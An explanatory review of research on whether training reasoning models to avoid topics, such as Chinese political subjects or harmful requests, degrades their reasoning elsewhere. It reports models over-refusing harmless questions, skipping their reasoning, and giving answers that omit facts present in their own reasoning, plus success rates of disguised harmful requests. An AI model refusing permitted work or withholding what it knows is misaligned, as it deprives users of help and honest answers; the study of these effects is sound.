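# Does training reasoning models to avoid a topic damage their reasoning elsewhere?

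## What is being asked, and what would count as damage

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. Topic suppression is training a model to avoid certain topics, as developers have done with some reasoning models. On a restricted topic, such a model refuses, evades or recites a set answer. Sometimes it also skips its chain of thought or ends it at once, which is called thought suppression. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, commonly skips its chain of thought on questions about Chinese politics.

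*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) separates "global" censorship, the refusals that nearly all developers build in, such as refusing to explain how to make explosives, from "local" censorship, which reflects the policies of one developer or its government. Users may care a great deal about the difference, but the training can look much the same in both cases, so experiments on safety refusals are some guide to political ones. Nobody can tell from the training alone whether it also changes the model's work on other subjects, for example whether a model that has learned to avoid Tiananmen Square is now worse at algebra.

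### From a prompt to a working to an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, turn the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A reasoning model works the same way. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write the process as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M takes a prompt x and its context C and produces thoughts T and an answer A. They find no obvious structural difference between most reasoning models and the chat models before them. The difference is that a reasoning model has learned to write its working first, between an opening and a closing marker.

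Each token of the answer depends on the text before it, so the working can change the answer. In a small example from *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a model went through the letters of "raspberry" and counted two r's. When the researchers blocked the marker that ends the working and appended "Wait", the model recounted and got three. A model that goes straight to its answer can't make that kind of correction first, so an empty working on an ordinary question would be a worrying sign.

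Two training methods give a model the habit of reasoning, and both can later change that habit. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the weights to make each token in a set of example texts more probable. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 questions with workings and answers, and its score on a school mathematics competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0% without the "Wait" trick. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own attempts, a program or a second model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version trained by RL alone, with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the working between the right markers. That version's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The released model went through several alternating stages of SFT and RL,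 the last of which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

A model can be trained to avoid a topic at any of these later stages. The crudest method is SFT on restricted questions, each paired with an empty reasoning trace and a one-line refusal.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes how LoRA freezes an original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small addition, so that the model computes with W₀ + αBA, where α is a scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the smallest possible version trains 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Earlier research suggests that LoRA causes less forgetting of other skills than full fine-tuning. LoRA limits the size of the change but does not confine it to one topic, because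 the addition takes part in every computation, whether the model is working on algebra or politics.

### Why training on one topic can reach others

No part of a language model stores only knowledge about Tibet. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) argues that SFT and RL update the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a detachable layer of refusals to a neutral core, as is commonly assumed. A weight update that makes a refusal more probable after one prompt can therefore change the probabilities of responses to any other prompt.

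Researchers have long called the general problem catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, by SFT and by RL, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. For the same gain on the new task, SFT caused a far greater loss of old abilities. The loss increased with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the original ones. In the language models, a curve fitted to that measure accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) similarly finds that, in a model of the same size, SFT disrupts more of the existing internal circuits than RL does.

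Curt refusals with no reasoning are very different from what a reasoning model would normally write, so on this account they could plausibly cause forgetting. This is only a reason to investigate, because none of these experiments trained a model to refuse, and a few dozen refusals are much less training than a whole course in chemistry.

### Suppression in the weights and filters around the model

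Some of the censorship users see comes from outside the model. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) write that developers can enforce censorship in training, through the choice of data, SFT or preference training, or at run time, through restrictive prompts and external guard systems. According to Lin, DeepSeek-R1's official app adds filters on the company's servers that interrupt or overwrite the model's replies, on top of the censorship already trained into its weights.

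An app can restrict sensitive topics much more than the model it runs. When Naseh and colleagues ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on their own machines, it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 politically sensitive prompts. The official web version of the same model was much stricter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another Alibaba model, Qwen3 Max, returned error messages instead of replies to sensitive prompts, and infers that a filter had stopped the prompts before they reached the model.

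A filter can do harm, for instance by blocking a harmless request that contains a listed word, but it cannot make the model worse at algebra because it doesn't change the weights. A restrictive prompt might distract the model for one conversation, but the effect ends when the prompt is removed. Only suppression learned in the weights can cause the spillover this question is about. The cleanest evidence comes from researchers who download the weights and run them without the company's app.

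### Three kinds of damage

**Reasoning accuracy** is the share of questions that the model gets right. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses the established name "safety tax" for the loss of reasoning performance that often follows safety training. Such a loss can arise because the model reasons worse or because it has stopped reasoning, and a plain score cannot tell these apart. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, therefore count how often a complete working is present and, separately, how often the answer is right when it is. After they fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers, it wrote a complete working on only 60% of school mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 80% overall and 98% where the working was present, which implies that it got only about half of the rest right. (The problems that still received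 a working may have been the easier ones, so the working need not explain the whole gap.)

**Calibration** is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives a hundred answers with 80% confidence, about eighty are correct. Calibration can get worse while accuracy stays the same. If a model still answers seventy questions in a hundred correctly but now states 95% confidence in all hundred answers, it has become less reliable for anyone who acts on them.

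**Honesty** means that the model's statements match what it treats as true in its working or its other answers. A wrong answer can be honest in this sense if the working contains the same mistake. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates a lack of honesty. The study counted topic keywords in DeepSeek-R1's workings and final answers for 99 heavily censored topics. In nearly every case the working contained considerably more of them, so material that the model had produced never reached the user. Honesty would be damaged elsewhere if the same kind of gap appeared in answers on unrestricted topics, such as the side effects of a drug.

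### Where "elsewhere" begins

Spillover is any effect of topic suppression on tasks outside the restricted topic. It can be hard to decide which tasks are outside it, for example when a developer has trained a model to avoid the political status of Tibet.

After suppression training, a model might fail a geometry problem that it used to solve. This is the clearest case of spillover, because nothing in the prompt touches the avoided topic. If the training caused the failure, it did so by changing the model in general.

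*A coding task for a firm in Tibet.* A user asks for payroll software for a company in Lhasa, and the model writes code with more faults than it did before the training. This is spillover too, since the right code does not depend on who governs Tibet. But the cause may be different, because the place name could trigger part of the trained avoidance in a model whose programming skill is intact. Changing only "Lhasa" to "Lisbon" in the prompt would help show whether the faults come from the place name or from damaged programming skill.

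*A harmless question that sounds sensitive.* A traveller asks what to pack for a trek to Lhasa and gets a refusal. Refusing harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones is over-refusal. It counts as spillover, because packing lies outside the restricted topic, but on its own it is no evidence of worse reasoning, calibration or honesty. Researchers need to count it separately, since a benchmark that marks a refusal as a wrong answer will turn over-refusal into an apparent loss of accuracy. (Yadav and colleagues use the word more broadly, and treat political censorship itself as over-refusal on the ground that the questions are not inherently harmful.)

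A student asks a history question on the restricted topic, such as what happened in Lhasa in March 1959, and receives a slogan. The answer may be inaccurate and dishonest, and people may object strongly to it, but it isn't spillover, because the training was meant to produce it.

Spillover is harder to identify in neighbouring topics. Naseh and colleagues trained a model on censored answers about Taiwan only, and the censorship spread to other Chinese political subjects. Whether that is spillover depends on what the developer meant to restrict. The model also answered unrelated science questions without writing out any reasoning, and did so more often as the number of censored examples rose. That is spillover whatever the developer intended, although Naseh and colleagues note that an answer given without written reasoning is not necessarily wrong.

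### The benchmarks

Five standard question sets recur in the research on reasoning accuracy and confidence.

- **AIME 2024** has 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, in two sittings of 15. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.
- **GPQA Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at graduate level. *SOD* (2026) puts experts at about 65%, non-experts at 34% and guessing at 25%.
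- **MATH-500** has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, which its makers drew at random from a larger set, as *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) explains.
- **GSM8K** has about 8,500 school word problems, of which *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) sets aside about 1,000 for testing.
- **MMLU-Pro** has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, according to *MMLU-Pro* (2024). *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses all of them.

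Scores are less precise on benchmarks with fewer questions. On AIME, one question is worth about three percentage points. If a model gets about half the questions right, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 9 points on AIME, 3.6 on GPQA Diamond and under half a point on MMLU-Pro. Randomness in generating the text adds more error. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed, with AIME among the worst cases.

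Some of these tests are also old. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the strongest models score close to the ceiling on MATH-500 and that several recent reports on leading models leave it out. Near-ceiling scores are less of a problem for finding damage than for ranking models, because a high score has plenty of room to fall. But mild damage could go unseen if the questions are too easy.

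### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

Testing a model before and after training it to refuse cannot by itself show that the refusals changed its score, because almost any further training can do so. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) trained two copies of a model on worked mathematics for the same number of updates. One copy saw a few hundred solutions about eight times each, while the other saw thousands of solutions once, and both then solved about 95% of the test problems. After a single pass over everyday instructions, with no refusal training, the first copy's score fell from 95.4% to 86.0% and the second's stayed the same. If that pass had consisted of refusals, anyone comparing the scores before and after would have attributed the whole fall to them.

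The experiment needs a control, made by giving a second copy of the same starting model the same amount of training on unrelated material. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows how much a control can change the conclusion. On 40% of the test prompts, a reasoning model fine-tuned on harmful medical answers ran out of tokens at least once before answering, while the original model almost never did. But a control fine-tuned on medical data with no harmful answers did so on 30%, and the study could not reliably distinguish the two results.

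Adding a control can even turn an apparent gain into a loss. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 worked solutions plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 77.0% to 81.2%, which suggests that the censored answers were harmless or even helpful. But a control model trained on the worked solutions alone scored 84.6%. The model trained with the censored answers scored 3.4 points lower than that, though on 500 questions the difference could still be chance.

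The control has to match the suppressed model in whether its training examples include workings, as well as in the number of updates. Twist and colleagues found that training on chemistry answers without workings, with no refusals in the data, was enough to make some models skip their reasoning on mathematics. If the refusals in an experiment have empty workings and the control's examples have full ones, either the refusing or the missing workings could explain a difference between the two models. Training the control on ordinary answers with empty workings would separate the two explanations.

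## How reasoning models behave on topics they were trained to avoid

Reasoning models avoid restricted topics in several ways, only some of which involve skipping the chain of thought. If a model learns to skip it, the habit could plausibly carry over to other tasks, such as algebra, and lower its scores there. Learning to refuse after a full chain of thought would leave the reasoning itself intact.

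### Four forms of avoidance

Models avoid a topic most abruptly when they leave their reasoning empty and then refuse. When Naseh and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it opened and closed its reasoning with nothing in between, then wrote "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question." *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) record the same sentence from smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. The identical wording suggests that the models memorised one reply. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) follows a common rule of thumb in calling a refusal "canned" when its exact text keeps recurring, and assuming that it comes from a moderation rule outside the model. The DeepSeek refusals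 weaken that rule of thumb, because the models' own weights produce the recurring text.

Far more often, R1 leaves its reasoning empty and recites a political statement. When Naseh and colleagues asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 wrote a paragraph saying that Taiwan has always belonged to China, with almost no history. One of the smaller models, asked about the geopolitical consequences of an invasion of Taiwan, replied that there was no "Taiwan issue". Software that detects refusals by looking for apologies would count both responses as ordinary answers.

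Other models reason about the topic before refusing. When asked to summarise what happened in Tiananmen Square, Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote a long chain of thought that covered the mourning for the reformist leader Hu Yaobang, the declaration of martial law and the killings of 3 and 4 June 1989. It then wrote in its chain of thought that it could not discuss China's internal affairs, and refused to answer. The security company CrowdStrike has also reported full plans followed by refusals in programming tasks.

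A model can also reason openly and then evade the question. In an example from Rager and colleagues, the model's reasoning includes a reminder that it should not discuss sensitive topics, and its answer proposes a chat about coding and logic problems instead. A model can also give an answer that looks complete but omits facts present in its reasoning. In other cases, the reasoning and the answer may agree. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* found the official position on Taiwan inside R1's reasoning, including a reminder to "accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". A full reasoning trace therefore doesn't prove that the model considered the question on its merits.

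### How often the working is empty

Cyberey and Evans measured how often three distilled models refused to answer or skipped their reasoning. DeepSeek made these models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on outputs from R1, a larger model. Each model gave one answer to each of 1,455 prompts on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party would probably find objectionable, 513 harmful requests and 500 everyday instructions. The researchers counted a refusal when the answer contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and skipped reasoning when the model closed its reasoning section immediately after opening it.

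| Model size (weights) | Political prompts: no working | Political prompts: refused | Harmful prompts: no working | Harmful prompts: refused | Harmless prompts: no working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 60% | 25% | 2% | 7% | 3% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 32% | 5% | 23% | 2% |
| 32 billion | 75% | 44% | 3% | 26% | 2% |

The models skipped their reasoning on most political prompts and hardly ever on anything else. Between 95% and 99% of political refusals came without reasoning, compared with 10% to 19% of refusals of harmful requests. When Cyberey and Evans asked for a graphic description of medieval torture, for example, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote two paragraphs weighing the user's possible motives against its guidelines before it declined. Experiments that teach a model to refuse harmful requests with empty reasoning therefore reproduce the way these models refuse political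 prompts, rather than the way they usually refuse harmful requests.

The models often skipped their reasoning without refusing to answer. Cyberey and Evans report that this happened in more than 44% of outputs for sensitive prompts, but their counts match that figure only as a share of the outputs without reasoning, where it ranges from 44% to 59% across the three models. As a share of all political prompts, it ranges from 33% to 44%. The subject seems to influence whether a model refuses or gives a set answer. Falun Gong, the Cultural Revolution and the Tiananmen protests mostly drew refusals, while questions about the status of Taiwan and Tibet mostly drew set answers.

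When these models skip their reasoning, they do so before it begins. After the marker that opens the reasoning, they produce either a single line break, which leads into ordinary reasoning, or a double one, which leads straight to the closing marker. Cyberey and Evans used the difference between the two probabilities as a score for thought suppression. The score was highest on average for political prompts, lower for harmful ones and lowest for harmless ones.

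Some prompts trigger the habit without mentioning China. When asked how to use brainwashing to change someone's beliefs, the 7-billion-parameter model left its reasoning empty and answered with a paragraph on core socialist values. The 32-billion-parameter model did much the same when asked about using propaganda to turn public opinion against someone. These are only two examples, but CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* reports the same pattern on a larger scale in questions about other countries' politics. On sensitive subjects such as human rights or ethnic minorities, the Chinese model Kimi switched to official Chinese messaging in about one answer in three, and DeepSeek in about one in four, whichever country the question was about. The trained topic may be closer to "political criticism" than to "China", which makes it harder to decide what counts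 as spillover.

### Whether skipping the working causes the refusal

DeepSeek-R1-70B, a distilled model built on Meta's Llama, usually refuses without writing any reasoning first, but missing reasoning does not always lead to a refusal. Rager and colleagues checked for missing reasoning in a balanced set of 300 refusals and other responses from the model. They found that 96% of the refusals had no reasoning (a recall of 0.96), but 40% of the responses without reasoning were not refusals (a precision of 0.60). If the set contained 150 of each kind, about 144 refusals and 96 other responses had no reasoning. Those other responses included short replies to harmless questions and longer ones that followed the official Chinese line.

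Rager and colleagues then took 100 harmless questions that the model normally answered and forced it to leave its reasoning empty. The model refused three of them, including one about types of tea and where they come from.

A finer measurement suggested some influence. The researchers compared the model's raw scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of its answer:

S = [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] with an empty working ÷ [score(Sorry) − score(Okay)] with a full working

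They obtained S = 3.43 ± 1.21 and concluded that the empty working makes refusal more likely even on harmless questions. That conclusion requires both differences to be positive. If "Okay" had the higher score in both cases, a ratio above one would mean that refusal became less likely. Either way, the shift was almost always too small to change the answer.

The simplest explanation is that a sensitive topic triggers both the skipped reasoning and the refusal or set answer. If the training examples paired sensitive questions with both, the model would learn to produce them together, and neither would have to cause the other. The experiment shows that skipping the written reasoning is not enough to make the model refuse a harmless question. Rager and colleagues did not force the skip on sensitive questions, so it might still contribute to refusals there. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang,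 Meier and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning can also reinforce refusal, as it did in another distilled version of R1.

The reasoning cut-off itself is therefore a weak explanation for refusals. It could still explain lower accuracy, which Rager and colleagues did not measure. If suppression training makes a model skip its reasoning on chemistry questions, their result suggests that the model will still answer nearly all of them. But more of the answers may be wrong, and a researcher who counted only refusals would miss those errors.

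### Which prompts DeepSeek-R1 censors

The largest collection of censored prompts comes from Naseh and colleagues. They identified 96 categories of sensitive topics in material that *China Digital Times* had saved after it was deleted from the Chinese internet, then gathered questions on those topics from Twitter, Reddit and a language model. They discarded any question that any of three comparison models flagged as harmful, and kept only those that R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer to 97.3% of the remaining 10,030 questions and refused the other 2.7%, with an empty reasoning trace every time.

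This mix looks quite different from the results of Cyberey and Evans, whose models refused about half of the political prompts on which they skipped their reasoning. The choice of prompts may explain part of the difference. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored about 83% of an existing public set of prompts on Chinese politics, because many were harmful. Their own filter removed such prompts.

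Naseh and colleagues included only prompts that R1 censored, so their collection cannot show how often R1 censors a subject. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 questions in 66 categories and more than 90% in 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for questions about the Great Leap Forward. The researchers also translated the 10,030 English prompts, and R1 censored 99.6% of the Chinese versions, 81% of the Korean and 61% of the Farsi.

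The task made the greatest difference to whether R1 censored its output. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate English translations of 1,965 articles that had been censored in China, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship. Sensitive names in the text were not enough to trigger it, so R1 was evidently responding to something about direct questions. This is mildly reassuring about spillover, though the researchers checked only for censorship and did not grade the quality of the summaries and translations.

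R1's sister model DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose chat model, censored only 13.4% of the same English prompts. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers chose the prompts based on R1's behaviour, but the gap is still wide enough to suggest that much of R1's avoidance came from training that V3 did not receive.

### Whether distilled models inherit the habit

The two studies disagree sharply about DeepSeek's distilled models. Naseh and colleagues ran their 10,030 prompts through all six and found censorship in 0.15% to 0.30% of responses. In most of those cases, the model wrote some reasoning text, often meaningless, before refusing or giving a stock answer. Cyberey and Evans found that three of the same models skipped their reasoning on 60% to 75% of political prompts.

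Harmful requests among Cyberey and Evans's prompts cannot explain this, because their models almost never skipped reasoning on those requests. A likelier cause is the format the software uses to present prompts to the model. Some formats force the model to start reasoning, while the one Cyberey and Evans used let it skip that step. If so, the habit of skipping reasoning is present in the distilled weights but appears only under some settings, and a test of spillover could miss it by using other settings.

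Distillation can pass on the habit of avoiding a topic. In Naseh and colleagues' Taiwan experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model trained with 30 censored examples censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten examples, the censorship rate was 82% when the examples gave set answers and 98.5% when they were refusals, perhaps because one fixed sentence is easier to learn than varied statements.

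The researchers trained six models with between one and 30 censored examples, and all six scored lower on MATH-500 (80.0% to 82.8%) than the control (84.6%). But more censored examples did not mean a lower score. The model trained with one scored 81.0%, almost the same as the model trained with 30. One example among 1,001 is unlikely to lower a model's score by 3.6 points, so the control may have scored high by chance. On GPQA Diamond, none of the six scored below the control. Training that made a model censor nearly every question about Taiwan therefore caused no clear loss of accuracy on these benchmarks.

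### Newer Chinese models

Chinese models still avoid these topics in 2026, but they no longer usually do so by refusing to answer. DeepSeek became stricter soon after the first R1. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), its May 2025 update was the most tightly controlled version the company had released by then, and it consistently gave template answers to sensitive questions.

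DeepSeek's recent models also refuse many requests based on claims critical of China. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often nineteen models complied with such requests and with requests based on benign claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the widest gap, complying with 96% of requests based on benign claims and 18% of those based on claims critical of China. V4 Pro's compliance rate dropped by 55 points, while ten of the nineteen models showed a drop of less than 10 points. Some of DeepSeek's refusals may come from a filter run by the company providing access rather than from the models' weights.

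Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, put hundreds of political questions to current models for the testing company Vals AI. DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead. One exception was GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights and listed documented abuses. Chinese models were also more favourable to China when questioned in Chinese than in English.

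Avoidance was also common in two other tests. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, covers a test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers in only 17% to 41% of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B censored 98 of 113 sensitive questions asked in Chinese. That figure comes from Interpretic AI, a company that publishes a decensored version of the same model, and an unnamed language model graded the answers.

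These tests scored answers and did not count how often the reasoning was left empty. Lingua Sinica describes a Z.ai model that stopped reasoning once a conversation turned to the activist Ai Weiwei. This differs from R1's behavior when it closes its reasoning before writing a word, and a filter in the app could also have caused the Z.ai model to stop. The best figures on skipped reasoning are still those for R1 and its distilled versions from 2025. Reciting the official line is not enough to show that a 2026 model skips its reasoning.

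## Reasoning accuracy after a model is taught to refuse without thinking

The best-known evidence that curt refusals damage reasoning comes from training on harmful questions, not political ones. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three reasoning models to refuse harmful questions, then tested all three on science and one on mathematics. In the worst case, average accuracy nearly halved. This loss of accuracy is now called the "safety tax", after the paper. One version of the training reduced the chain of thought to a single fixed sentence, which is similar to how DeepSeek's models skip their reasoning on Chinese politics.

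### The Safety Tax experiment

All three models have about 32 billion weights and started from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. Two of them, s1.1-32B and LIMO32B, learned to reason from roughly a thousand worked examples each, while DeepSeek's distilled 32B model learned from hundreds of thousands.

Huang and colleagues used two sets of refusals, each with 1,000 harmful questions. They assembled the first, DirectRefusal, by pairing every question with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a polite refusal. The second is a sample from SafeChain, a larger collection that Jiang, Xu and colleagues built for *SafeChain* (2025). Its refusals follow several paragraphs of reasoning. For a request for classified details of FBI investigations, for instance, the reasoning covers why someone might want them, what the law says and who could get hurt.

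The training was full fine-tuning by SFT, with five passes over the 1,000 examples. With DirectRefusal it took ten minutes on eight GPUs. Huang and colleagues then tested s1.1-32B on three of the standard benchmarks. They also put 1,000 new harmful questions to each of the three models, and had another model judge how many of the replies were harmful. These are the results for s1.1-32B, with the percentages converted to numbers of questions:

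| | AIME 2024 (of 30) | GPQA Diamond (of 198) | MATH-500 (of 500) | Average accuracy | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 5 (16.67%) | 80 (40.40%) | 326 (65.20%) | 40.76% | 16.70% |
| s1.1-32B | 12 (40.00%) | 116 (58.59%) | 458 (91.60%) | 63.40% | 60.40% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 4 (13.33%) | 70 (35.35%) | 244 (48.80%) | 32.49% | 0.80% |
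| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 9 (30.00%) | 102 (51.52%) | 437 (87.40%) | 56.31% | 30.80% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful replies, but it left the model with lower scores on all three benchmarks than the original chat model had before it was trained to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy far less, but it also prevented far fewer harmful replies.

How much of this could be chance? A rough test divides the difference between two scores by its standard error:

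z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of correct answers before and after training, and n is the number of questions. Chance alone seldom gives a z above 2. For DirectRefusal, z is 2.4 on AIME, 4.8 on GPQA and 16.7 on MATH-500. For SafeChain, it is 0.8, 1.4 and 2.2. The DirectRefusal losses on GPQA and MATH-500 are therefore too large to attribute to chance. SafeChain's z is above 2 only on MATH-500, and only slightly, but all three of its scores fell, so a small real loss is the most likely explanation.

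The z value overstates the evidence from the AIME result because the formula ignores variation between runs of the same model. Jiang and colleagues recorded an equally large swing in the other direction, with an 8-billion-parameter model going from 5 correct answers to 13 after SafeChain training. Practising refusals is unlikely to have made the model better at competition mathematics.

Huang and colleagues tested the other two models' reasoning on GPQA only.

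| Correct answers on GPQA Diamond (of 198) | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 116 | 70 | 102 |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B model | 110 | 80 | 108 |
| LIMO32B | 98 | 69 | 82 |

Guessing would get about 50 questions right. After DirectRefusal training, DeepSeek's model answered 30 fewer questions correctly and LIMO32B answered 29 fewer. Both drops are about three standard errors, so the effect does not depend on one unusual model. DeepSeek's much longer reasoning training did not clearly protect its model. The losses from SafeChain on these two models are small enough to be due to chance. SafeChain also did little to make them safer. Harmful replies fell from 50.7% to 42.1% for DeepSeek's model and rose from 29.5% to 30.5% for LIMO32B.

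### Lost ability, shorter working or refused questions

Huang and colleagues do not report how long the model's reasoning was on math problems or how many problems it refused, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether the model lost ability, stopped reasoning too early or refused to answer.

DirectRefusal training may well shorten the model's reasoning on other problems, because every training example has a thought of only six words. The paper compares thought lengths on just one question, about a Spanish swear word. The original model's thought was more than 700 words long, the SafeChain version's was more than 200, and the DirectRefusal version's was six. But this was a harmful question, where the training was meant to produce a short thought, so the comparison doesn't show how long the model reasoned about algebra.

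The model's score falling below the original chat model's doesn't prove that it lost ability. Chat models commonly write out their steps in the answer, whereas a reasoning model that has ended its reasoning may go straight to a result. Giving the same problems to s1.1-32B without the refusal training, and forcing its reasoning to be empty, would show how much skipping the reasoning can lower the score on its own. Jiang and colleagues used this method, which they call ZeroThink, to make models safer without any training, but they did not measure its effect on mathematics. It raised one 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe responses on a set of harmful requests from 36.4% to 99.7%.

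Zhang, Loye and colleagues came closer to true thought suppression in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They fine-tuned four models on 1,000 harmful prompts, each paired with empty reasoning and the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." To discourage over-refusal, they added 100 harmless prompts with full reasoning and answers from R1. The table gives scores before and after fine-tuning, in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a set of 166 competitive programming problems, and the last column averages the results for plain harmful requests and for harmful requests disguised by two methods.

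| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 93.0 → 90.8 | 49.2 → 52.5 | 33.1 → 31.9 | 63.3 → 63.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.8 → 59.2 | 39.2 → 41.7 | 38.6 → 31.9 | 60.0 → 34.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.4 → 93.6 | 80.8 → 80.8 | 63.9 → 25.9 | 60.0 → 1.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.2 → 52.2 | 71.7 → 52.5 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 52.0 → 26.7 |

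The two large losses were in different subjects. After the training, Qwen3-14B solved 43 programming problems, down from 106, but its mathematics accuracy hardly changed. The 32B model kept its programming accuracy but no longer solved 200 of the 461 MATH-500 problems it had solved before.

A general loss of ability would be an odd explanation for this. AIME is much harder than MATH-500, and a model that had become bad at mathematics should still find the easier set easier. The 32B model instead lost 40 points on the easy set and 19 on the hard one, and finished at about 52% on both. That looks more like a model that now skips or shortens its working on some kinds of prompt, perhaps including the plainer questions in MATH-500. Zhang, Loye and colleagues don't give the lengths of the workings, so this remains an inference from the scores. Refusals are a less likely cause. When the researchers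 tried harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the 14B and 32B models refused only 4.0% and 3.3% of them. (The 100 harmless training prompts came from the same collection, which may flatter those figures.)

Qwen3-14B also learned to refuse with an empty reasoning trace and kept its accuracy in mathematics. The 7B model's accuracy held up too, but this is weaker evidence that the training leaves reasoning intact. Harmful requests succeeded exactly as often as before, so the training had not produced the suppression whose side effects are in question.

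### How little reasoning is enough

Zhang, Loye and colleagues also replaced the empty workings with short ones. In one set, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a brief assessment of each request before refusing. In another, it marked yes or no for each item on a fixed list of eight kinds of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and misinformation. These examples averaged 155 and 176 tokens respectively, compared with 17 for the empty workings and their refusals.

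Most of the damage disappeared when the refusals included reasoning. The 32B model averaged 73.5% on the three benchmarks before training and 54.4% after training on refusals with empty workings, but 75.3% with the short assessments and 74.8% with the checklist. The figures for Qwen3-14B, in the same order, were 80.0%, 66.8%, 77.0% and 79.0%. The 8B model, however, lost a few points under every kind of refusal, with or without reasoning.

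These comparisons hold the number of examples and the type of harmful request constant, so they are better evidence than a simple before-and-after test. They indicate that training a model to refuse does little harm to its reasoning accuracy if the model does some thinking before it refuses.

Training on short reasoning also made the models safer. Harmful requests succeeded between 1.3% and 12.7% of the time after training on the brief assessments, depending on the model, and between 2.7% and 7.3% after training on the checklist. After training on long refusals copied from R1 under its usual prompt, they succeeded 31% to 58% of the time. Zhang, Loye and colleagues attributed part of the problem to reasoning that rejected the dangerous request but wavered over harmless details, such as whether to keep up a persona the user had asked for. In a smaller test on the 7B model, removing all the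 other faulty examples did not help, but removing these as well cut the success rate from 45% to 21%. So a developer can get reliable refusals with short reasoning, instead of very long reasoning or none.

### The missing control

Neither experiment includes a control trained on equally short, harmless text, so it is unclear whether the refusals mattered at all.

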